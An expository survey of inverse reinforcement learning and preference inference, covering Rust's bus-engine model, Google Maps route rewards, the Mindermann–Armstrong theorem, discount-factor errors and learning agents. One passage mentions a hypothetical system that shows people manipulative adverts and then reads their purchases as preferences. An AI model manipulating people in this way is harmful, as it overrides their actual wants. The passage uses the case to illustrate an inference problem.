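The newer buses cover about 3,550 miles a month, so an engine reaches 200,000 miles in about 56 months. Rust estimates that the extra operating cost rises steadily over that time from zero to $150 a month, for a total of about $4,200. But operating costs could instead stay constant while a worn engine becomes more expensive to replace in ways the workshop's figures leave out, such as lost scrap value. If this hidden cost grows with mileage and reaches $4,200 at 200,000 miles, Zurcher pays the same total, but later. With a discount factor of 0.9999 the delay hardly matters, and a small adjustment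 to the monthly costs offsets it exactly. He would then make the same choices with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the log which account is true. The $3.75 estimate therefore depends on the assumption that replacement cost doesn't rise with mileage.

If engines cost $1,000 more at every mileage, both accounts would predict the same change in Zurcher's behaviour, because the increase is added to two rewards that were already equivalent. Their predictions would differ if the company doubled each bus's monthly mileage. An engine would then reach 200,000 miles in 28 months, which would halve the accumulated operating cost to about $2,100 but leave the hidden replacement cost at $4,200.

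Rawat and Rust call the choice of a reference reward "far from innocuous" for this reason. They also cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who show that important classes of predictions do not depend on which normalisation the observer picks.

Sometimes there is a good reason for the choice. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied serialised fiction, where readers decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who quits pays nothing more and gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. This is easier to defend than assuming a constant cost of replacing an engine, although it still ignores whatever else the reader might do with the time.

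### Predicting a change that has never happened

An observer who only wanted to predict Zurcher's next replacements could regress his decisions on mileage. The regression would estimate the share of engines he replaces in each mileage band, without assuming anything about his patience or costs. Economists call this a reduced-form model, as opposed to a structural model, which recovers preferences.

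A regression can also predict the effect of a change in policy if the log contains similar changes. Engine prices had hardly changed in Madison, so, as Rust pointed out, the data would cluster around one price and many different demand curves would fit them. His structural model can predict demand at other prices by changing RC and solving Zurcher's problem again, but the predictions still depend on his assumptions. The patient and impatient models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price, but the impatient one predicts more at low prices and fewer at high ones.

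The Danish car tax is the same problem on a national scale. If Denmark had raised and lowered the tax many times, a regression might have measured the response directly. Gillingham and colleagues instead used a structural model, which also covers the used-car market because cheaper new cars lower the price of used ones. According to Rawat and Rust, the main result is that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, increase the state's total revenue from cars, and reduce CO₂ emissions.

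These simulations are right only if the model describes owners' tastes and the car market well enough under taxes far from any in the data. Some structural models have passed a direct test. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated one using only the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment changed behaviour in the treated group. This supports that model's assumptions, but other models need their own tests.

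### Google's route preferences

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning on a far larger scale in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They inferred a reward for every road segment from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The states are road segments, the actions are turns, and an episode ends at the traveller's destination. The reward depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type, plus a separate adjustment for each connection in the network.

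Google learned rewards instead of a policy because a policy must specify which turn to take for every destination, while a single set of rewards works for all of them. Given a reward for each road segment, an ordinary route-finding program can find the best path between any two points, even if no recorded traveller had driven between them.

The main result of *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, meaning a relative gain in the share of trips on which the traveller's route exactly matches the suggested one. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8%, with a baseline that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6%. The gain of about 24% is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. It is not a worldwide figure, because two-wheeler data did not exist everywhere. In the test cities, the share rose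 from about 45% to 56%.

An exact match is a strict test, since one different turn on a trip of a hundred segments counts as a failure. A more lenient measure divides the number of segments the two routes share by the number that appear in either. On that measure, the score for worldwide driving rose from 0.69 to 0.72. Both measures test predictions on the same road network as the training data, for trips from earlier or later dates.

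Good predictions on these tests do not show that the rewards are the travellers' utilities. Suppose we add a two-minute penalty for entering a neighbourhood and a two-minute bonus for leaving it. For any given start and destination, every route's total changes by the same amount, so the best route and the match rate stay the same. But the change would affect predictions of whether people will shop in that neighbourhood or elsewhere.

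It is also hard to tell from this measure how travellers make decisions. Barnes and colleagues compared several behaviour models. In one, a driver judges each turn by the best route that follows it. In another, the driver takes account of every possible route. Their own method considers all routes nearby and only the best one further ahead. With the largest reward model, these three matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of driving trips in the test cities.

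Some of the learned rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This improved the directions, but it doesn't mean that drivers especially liked the road. According to the paper, some learned rewards will not reflect travellers' true preferences.

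The trips are also hard to interpret because Google recorded them while its navigation was running. A driver who followed the directions may have been showing trust in the app more than a preference for the route. In addition, the model gives all travellers in a region the same rewards, an average over people that a later section discusses.

Testing whether such a model has captured preferences would require a change to the roads or to the cost of using them. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review the research on route choice and find little evidence of this kind. They argue that held-out trips measure prediction only for the same population and network. A new toll would test how drivers trade money against time, and a closed bridge would test how they rank routes they had rarely needed. If many drivers moved to the same road, forecasting the result would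 require a model of the congestion they caused as well as correct preferences.

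## When the agent's rationality is unknown

Each inference so far has relied on a behaviour model that the observer chose in advance. Rust treated Harold Zurcher as a careful planner, and Google's researchers assumed that drivers favour better routes, with some noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off unpleasant tasks, misjudging risks and planning only a few steps ahead. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who doesn't already know an agent's mistakes cannot infer both the mistakes and the rewards from behaviour alone. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help.

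### Three explanations of one angler

Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner models the agent's behaviour, including all of its skill, bias and forgetfulness, and the observer has to infer it rather than assume it. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. In the theorem, the observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add no information.

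The angler of the first section fishes when the pond is full and waits when it is low. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward for fishing a full pond | Reward for fishing a low pond | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest return | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest return | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Fish when full and wait when low, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

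In the first row, the angler likes catching fish and plans well. In the second, she hates catching fish and always does what is worst for her. Choosing the lowest return under −R is the same as choosing the highest under R, so she always behaves like the first angler. In the third row, she has no preferences and acts from habit.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. The theorem's proof is just that, for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that maps the reward to the policy, namely the one that produces that policy whatever the reward.

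Records from a second environment helped to identify the reward when the observer knew the behaviour model, but they don't help here. If a drought stops the pond from refilling, the first and second anglers both start to fish when the pond is low. The third explanation also fits once we add one more habit, "in a drought, fish a low pond".

A helper who acts on a wrongly inferred reward can do a lot of harm. Regret is the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Let R be a reward function that allows the largest regret, M. The worst policy under R is the best one under −R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to M. One of them must be at least M/2, and the helper cannot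 tell from the agent's behaviour whether R or −R is true.

The ambiguity also matters for programs that influence the people they observe. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. The purchases alone don't show whether the adverts changed what people want or led them to act against what they want.

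### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

A common rule, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. A short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The pair with no preferences comes close to this minimum because it consists of the policy, a short wrapper and a reward of zero.

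Two other unwanted pairs come equally close. In the first, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The second negates both that planner and that reward.

A goal often describes behaviour in far fewer bits than a list of habits. When it does, the shortest program for the policy can use the goal too, by containing a sensible planner and a sensible reward and computing the actions from them. The "habit" in the third explanation can consist of that entire program, which has the same length whichever part of it the observer calls the reward.

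Negation causes a similar problem for the pair the observer is looking for. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. If (p, R) describes a person well, then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour. Describing the second pair takes only two extra negations, so favouring simpler descriptions does little to distinguish a plausible reward from its opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language in which we measure length. A language could be designed so that the single symbol "0" stood for the intended pair, while every other pair took millions of bits. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which turning a compatible pair into one of the unwanted pairs, or negating it, adds at most a small constant c to the program's length. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Even a small constant may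 have a large effect, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. That difference would come from the choice of language, and no observation of the agent could correct it.

These proofs show that the unwanted pairs are among the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify how strong it is for each product and each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The intended pair would have to settle all these points, many of which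 the policy leaves open. This conjecture is less secure than the proofs, but the case against simplicity doesn't need it. If the pairs were nearly equal in complexity, the observer would still have no good reason to choose the intended one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the unwanted pairs above but still allow mixtures, such as an agent that acts from habit in half of all situations and pursues an artificial reward in the rest.

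### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a related problem that he calls the easy goal inference problem. An observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

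To help the person do better than she would alone, the observer has to decide which of her actions reflect her goals and which are errors, and that requires a model of human error. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts the person perfectly, and following it would only reproduce her behaviour, mistakes included. Better predictions therefore cannot replace the assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong show to be missing.

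Christiano doubts that a model of human error would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models can work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect such models to be enough for designing a city or running a company.

One response is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited brainpower. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that this could, in theory, make many biases look sensible for the environments in which humans evolved. But they reject the assumption this requires, that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano likewise thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what the observer wants to know.

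### Which errors in the behaviour model are harmless

In practice, an observer has to choose some behaviour model, and it will be at least slightly wrong. According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the mathematics of inferring rewards, inferring rewards from behaviour may still be feasible if errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the model. If small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, researchers should probably give up on the approach.

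Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless for the standard models, using two tests of the inferred reward. The weaker test requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational does well on the weaker test, correctly identifying the best policies for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in each state. Suppose the angler picks the better action on 90% of mornings, however much is at stake. With β = 3, the observer infers that the better action is worth (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73 more in both states. The true differences are 2.67 when the pond is full and 0.33 when it is low. The observer still concludes correctly that she should fish a full pond and leave a low one alone, but wrongly believes that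 the two mistakes are equally bad.

On the stricter test, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which rescales the rewards without changing their order. The maximum causal entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. A model that assumes perfect optimisation is not robust to any error on either test, because it treats every action the agent takes as optimal.

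Small errors in the observed policy can also lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. An agent that cares very little about which of two actions it takes might pick one of them 50.1% of the time, and a slight error in the estimate could make it seem to prefer the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model guarantees a roughly correct reward from a slightly incorrect policy. In a continuous model, small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy. They note, however, that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero. An observer with good reason to think that the agent cares more about its choices could ignore those cases.

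### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate explain why with a small example, to which we add numbers. An agent can go straight to its destination, for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour, with a reward of 0 for each step. It is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, so it goes straight 73% of the time. The observer knows β and the reward for going straight, but believes γ is 0.89.

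To explain the 73%, the two steps of the detour must satisfy

first reward + 0.89 × second reward = 0.

The true rewards, 0 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do −178 and 200. With the second pair, an agent with the real discount factor, γ = 0.9, would value the detour at −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, which is more than the 1 it gets for going straight. An observer who inferred these rewards would conclude that an agent with γ = 0.9 should take the detour, although the real agent is better off going straight.

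This is potential shaping with a slightly wrong discount factor, and with larger potentials, a smaller mismatch can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum. They prove that in every environment where actions affect what happens next, if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

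A learning method built to favour some rewards over others does not avoid this problem, because the true reward may be one it does not favour. Outside knowledge about the true reward can help in a particular case. If the observer knew that neither step of the detour could be worth more than 10 or less than −10, the error in γ would change the value of the detour by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is too little to reverse the choice. The theorem shows that the observer cannot infer such a limit from behaviour, but it does not imply that every slightly wrong discount factor causes a large error in practice.

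### The wrong kind of discounting

The observer may also be wrong about the form of discounting. So far, we have assumed exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first step of delay matters much more than later ones. People can therefore change their minds as a reward or a cost gets closer. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

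Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Before buying, the agent values the full plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the plan is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Three agents with these same rewards could behave in three different ways:

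- A resolute agent follows its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership because it expects to exercise, then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership.

Suppose the agent is naive and chooses between actions by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. It buys the membership 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time. The observer knows β and knows that going home is worth 0, but assumes exponential discounting. From the 27%, the observer infers that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. An exponential discounter would foresee this when deciding whether to join, so it would not find the membership attractive for the exercise. To explain the 73%, the observer must therefore assign the purchase itself a reward of +1, when the true reward is −1. A program that acted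 on this inference would keep buying memberships for someone who dislikes paying for them. The error is harmful because the agent's most likely choice, joining and then going home, is not its best plan under the observer's assumed model.

Using the right behaviour model removes this error but does not identify the reward. An observer who knows that the agent is naive and discounts hyperbolically can explain the 73% and 27% with the true rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. But rewards of 1, −1 and 0 give exactly the same percentages. A patient adviser with γ = 0.9 would recommend exercise under the first set of rewards, since −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and advise against it under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes must end, an observer of a hyperbolic discounter cannot work out the best policy for an exponential one,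 except possibly when the two discount the first step of delay by the same amount.

### Which premise to give up

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Their theorem's premises are that the agent may have any planner and that its policy is the only evidence. Every proposed solution gives up at least one of these premises.

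An observer can drop the first premise by using assumptions from psychology to restrict the possible planners. Skalse and Abate describe several attempts to do this. Evans and colleagues allowed for an approximate form of hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors can shrink as the model improves. This finding is more encouraging than the theorems about discount factors, which concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case. Even an accurate model can leave important questions open, though, as the gym example shows.

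The second premise no longer holds if the observer knows the reward in some tasks. The agent's behaviour in those tasks then gives direct evidence about the planner. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. The observer must also assume that the agent plans in much the same way in tasks where the observer does not know the reward. Later sections discuss this assumption.

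The observer could also ask the agent, but this doesn't by itself escape the theorem, because speaking is also an action. If the angler says that she likes catching fish, the perverse explanation still fits, since she may hate it and say the opposite because that is the worst thing for her to say. Her statement becomes evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and report it truthfully. This assumption again restricts the planner, though only the part that produces speech. It is reasonable in everyday life, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their account of their values can depend on how they are asked.

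The observer could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program, the observer could tell which from its code. A program that wanted the money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while one that wanted to flatter Bob would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below one half.

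This drops the premise that the policy is the only evidence, but it assumes the observer knows that the number labelled "chance of winning" is an estimate of that chance. With a person, the observer would have to find the corresponding brain processes and decide which represent beliefs and which represent wants.

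## Watching an agent that is still learning

Inexperience is a common cause of mistakes. Someone new to a film service may try romances and documentaries before she finds out that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, but assuming that she improves with practice rules out the arbitrary irrationality described in the previous section. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer from this assumption.

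In one model, a learner takes an action at each of T steps and sees its reward. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the reward function at every step. The simplest version has no states, so each action always brings the same reward.

### Two models of a learner

One model limits the learner's regret, which here means the total reward the best action would have earned over T steps, minus the total the learner earned. A learner with regret of at most f(T) counts as "no-regret" if f(T)/T approaches zero as T grows. If f(T) is √T, for example, regret is at most 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the limit on average regret falls from 0.01 per step to 0.001. The model does not specify whether or how the learner explores.

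The other model is a learner that is Boltzmann-rational with respect to its current reward estimates. These estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that their average error goes to zero. But β stays fixed, so the learner keeps making mistakes even after its estimates become accurate. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 3, it eventually takes the worse action on 4.7% of steps and loses an average of 0.047 in reward per step indefinitely. Its regret grows in proportion to T, so it is not a no-regret learner.

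### Three measures of error

Best-response error is the true reward lost by taking the action with the highest predicted reward. Value error is the largest difference between any action's predicted and true rewards. If two actions have true rewards (1, 0) and predicted rewards (1, 0.9), the best-response error is zero and the value error is 0.9.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also compare the choice probabilities that a Boltzmann-rational agent would have under the predicted and the true rewards. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each measure, they ask whether the average error per step can be made to vanish:

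| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Yes | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities (KL) | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| Reward values | Impossible to guarantee | Yes, once the learner has tried every action |

### Copying the last action

For a no-regret learner, the predictor can assign a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to everything else. From the second step on, its best-response error equals the learner's loss at the previous step, and these losses add up to at most f(T). At the first step, the predictor has no earlier action to copy and has to guess, which adds at most 1 to the error if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

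When there are states, the predictor can copy the learner's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound its loss by |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states and the |S| term allows a loss of 1 for the first guess in each state. The bound also seems to require that a wrong guess does no lasting damage. Suppose the first action leads permanently either to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step or to a room that gives no reward. A learner that goes straight to the rewarding room has no regret, but a predictor whose first guess leads to the other room loses almost T.

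### Why the gap stays hidden

Copying the learner's actions can reveal which action is best, but not how much better it is. Suppose a learner takes the first of two actions at every step. It has zero regret whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (1, 0.9). The predictor gets the same record in both cases, so its estimates are the same. Estimating the second action's reward as 0.45 minimizes the worst-case error, but that estimate is still off by 0.45 in both cases, and more steps don't reduce the error.

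The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses the same argument with rewards that have the same sum, such as (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so giving the predictor the sum would not help. The two reward functions also give a Boltzmann-rational agent different choice probabilities, which rules out a guarantee for the KL measure. A no-regret learner may happen to choose the best action from the start, which creates the same difficulty as the perfect optimiser discussed earlier.

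### What graded mistakes reveal

A Boltzmann learner with β = 3 eventually takes the first action on 95% of steps if the rewards are (1, 0), but on only 57% if they are (1, 0.9). As with the angler at the low pond, the frequency of its mistakes reveals the gap. The predictor of Abdel Sadek and colleagues treats the share of steps on which the learner has taken each action so far, p(a), as a Boltzmann policy and solves for the rewards:

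R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + σ/k.

Here k is the number of actions and σ is the sum of their rewards. For shares of 57.4% and 42.6%, the first term is 0.05 for one action and −0.05 for the other. If the rewards sum to 1.9, the estimates are 1 and 0.9. The predictor must be given σ and β in advance, because they cannot be inferred from the choices.

The estimates contain error because the learner's choices vary by chance and because its early misjudgements remain in the running shares. If the learner's total estimation error grows like √T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error goes to zero. But the bound also divides by the probability of the rarest action, which is about 1 in 22,000 for a fully informed learner with β = 10 and rewards of (1, 0). The bound also excludes errors made before the learner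 has tried every action, and that period could be most of the record.

When the environment has states, the same method recovers the value of each action in each state, including future rewards, provided the predictor knows the sum of these values in every state. These sums supply the one number per state that, by the earlier theorem, a fully known policy leaves undetermined.

The conjectures concern how fast the other two errors can fall for a Boltzmann learner. Without states, the proposed bound on total KL error is of order β√(kT). The result on reward values already implies that the average best-response error vanishes once the learner has tried everything, because if every estimate is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best. The conjectured bound would be stronger, because it covers the early steps and has no penalty for rare actions.

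### When the observer knows how the agent learns

The impossibility result concerns a predictor that must work for every no-regret learner. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that one low-regret learner can reveal the size of the gap if the observer knows its algorithm. One of their examples is successive elimination, which tries all the options in turn and drops an option when its average reward falls too far below the leader's. The required margin shrinks as the number of tries n grows:

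margin = 2√(2 log T / n).

The observer knows this formula, so it can estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. Over a million steps, a learner with average rewards of (1, 0) drops the second option after about 110 tries, while one with (1, 0.9) takes about 11,000. Their regrets are about 110 and 1,100, both tiny compared with a million.

Another algorithm could hide the gap completely. An explore-then-commit learner might choose at random for the first 10,000 steps and then stay with whichever option did better. The length of this trial period does not depend on the rewards. The learner's regret per step also vanishes as T grows, if the trial period lengthens more slowly than T. Guo and colleagues also prove that when the learner tries the worse option n times on average, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than 1/√n, so a learner that tries bad options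 less often reveals less about them.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's current estimate of the gap, which may differ from the true gap. They study methods close to Thompson sampling, in which a learner chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner has tried each of two options about 25 times. It picks the worse-looking option 36% of the time if it estimates the gap at 0.1, but only 0.02% of the time if it estimates the gap at 1. The observer can work out the learner's uncertainty from the number of tries, then use it to convert the choice probability into the estimated gap.

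After 2,500 tries of each option, even a learner that believes in a gap of 0.1 picks the worse-looking option only 0.02% of the time, so no realistic record of its choices could distinguish a gap of 0.1 from one of 0.9. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the steps on which the learner is still exploring. The observer needs to know the learner's starting beliefs and how noisy the rewards are, and must also estimate the choice probabilities. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues made that estimate possible by having the learner update its beliefs only after every 500 to 2,000 choices.

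### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that learners can sometimes be more informative than agents that already know their environment. In their simplest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B usually produces a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, the two actions are equivalent. A Boltzmann-rational agent that knows this chooses each action equally often, whichever fruit it prefers, so its choices reveal nothing about its preference. A learner that tries A and gets an apple becomes more likely to choose A again if it prefers apples, and less likely if it prefers bananas. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from this change. If swaps are rare, the informed agent reveals more than the learner.

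Watching an agent learn can even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built four such rewards, and watching a learner with β = 5 for 500 episodes was enough to identify which one it had. The two-state example from earlier suggests why. An agent with the extreme reward gets 9.307 when it first leaves A, which an agent with the flat reward does not. If it has not yet learned that B is a worse place to be, the 9.307 makes it more likely to leave A again.

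In a small grid world with 25 candidate rewards, the learner was more informative than the informed agent at β = 2 and less informative at β = 10. The observer knew the learning rule in all these simulations. The results do not contradict the impossibility result, which allows for learners that never explore. When the observer instead mistook a learner for an informed agent, or the reverse, the probability it gave to the true reward after 181 episodes was barely above the initial 4%. An error in one setting of the learning rule usually did much less harm.

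### Changing what the actions pay

An observer who doesn't know the learning rule can still find the gap by changing the rewards. For the learner that always chooses the first action, the observer can add 0.5 to the reward for the second. If the original rewards were (1, 0.9), the second action now yields 0.4 more per step, so a no-regret learner must eventually switch. If they were (1, 0), the first action still yields more, so the learner has no reason to switch.

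*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who can make such payments can learn any no-regret agent's utilities as precisely as desired, up to a constant. Raising the payment until the agent switches actions is unreliable because a long history of other payments can delay the agent's response. The paper's method instead keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible. The average payments then approach the utilities with their signs reversed. For utilities of (1, 0), the average payment for the second action ends up 1 higher than for the first, and for (1, 0.9) the difference is 0.1.

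Changing prices can provide similar evidence without an experiment. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied advertisers who bid for space beside Microsoft's search results. The observer knows the auction rules and can calculate what other bids would have won and cost. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks for an extra $50, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $30. An advertiser with no regret must value a click at $3 to $5. If its total regret may be as high as $10, the range widens to $2 to $6. Nekipelov and colleagues computed every combination of value and regret that fits the bids. They estimated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value.

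Microsoft's data did not include the advertisers' true values. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the approach on 120 people bidding in simulated auctions, each with an assigned value per click. They estimated each person's value as the one that would give that person's bids the lowest regret. In auctions where bidding one's true value is always best, the typical error was 23.37%, almost the same as the 23.38% from averaging each person's bids. The typical error of the regret-based estimates was about 40% for the lowest-value bidders and 13% for the highest. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much and lost over half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, so the assumption of low regret was false for them.

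### Demonstrators who never become optimal

A limit on regret can also replace the assumption of an optimal demonstrator when the agent isn't learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a stated limit ε on how far its return falls short of the best possible. Together, these limits define the feasible reward set.

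Suppose a demonstrator takes the second of two actions 30% of the time, and its average reward is at most 0.05 below that of the better action. The observer can rule out rewards of (1, 0), which would put the demonstrator 0.3 short. Rewards of (1, 0.9) are still possible because they would put it only 0.03 short. The first action can be better by at most 0.17, but the second could also be better by up to 0.07. Equal rewards are always possible, so these limits alone never prove that one action is better than the other.

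Kim and colleagues chose the reward in the feasible set that most favours the demonstrators over a much worse policy. They tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They scored the inferred reward by how far the truly best policy fell short under it. This measured whether the reward supported the right behaviour, not whether its values were correct. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum entropy method, which fits a single reward to everything the demonstrators did, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

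The approach depends on knowing the limits. A limit set too low can exclude the true reward, and one set too high rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results on separate data.

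## A regression predictor trained on behaviour with known rewards

Without reward labels, an observer has to assume how an agent's rewards lead to its actions. An observer who knows the rewards behind some of the behaviour can learn that connection from examples. One way is to learn how agents act on a given reward, then use that to infer a new agent's rewards from its actions. Another is to train a regression predictor that estimates rewards directly from behaviour.

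### Learning the agent's mistakes first

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how an agent's planner turns rewards into actions, including the planner's mistakes. To get around Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, they assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks and that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some of those tasks. They call the first assumption strong because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

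The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the usual step-by-step calculation of state values. For each task with known rewards, the network receives the map and the rewards, and training adjusts its weights until its action probabilities match the agent's. The observer then freezes the weights and, for a task with unknown rewards, starts from a guess and adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces the agent's behaviour.

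Shah and colleagues tested this on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. They simulated six kinds of agent: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule. The observer had 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

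| How the observer modelled the agent | Optimal agent | Noisy naive agent | Average over all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the agent's own behaviour | 86.9 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents | 73.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87.3 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Exact calculation for an optimal agent | 98.1 | 47.7 | 71.9 |

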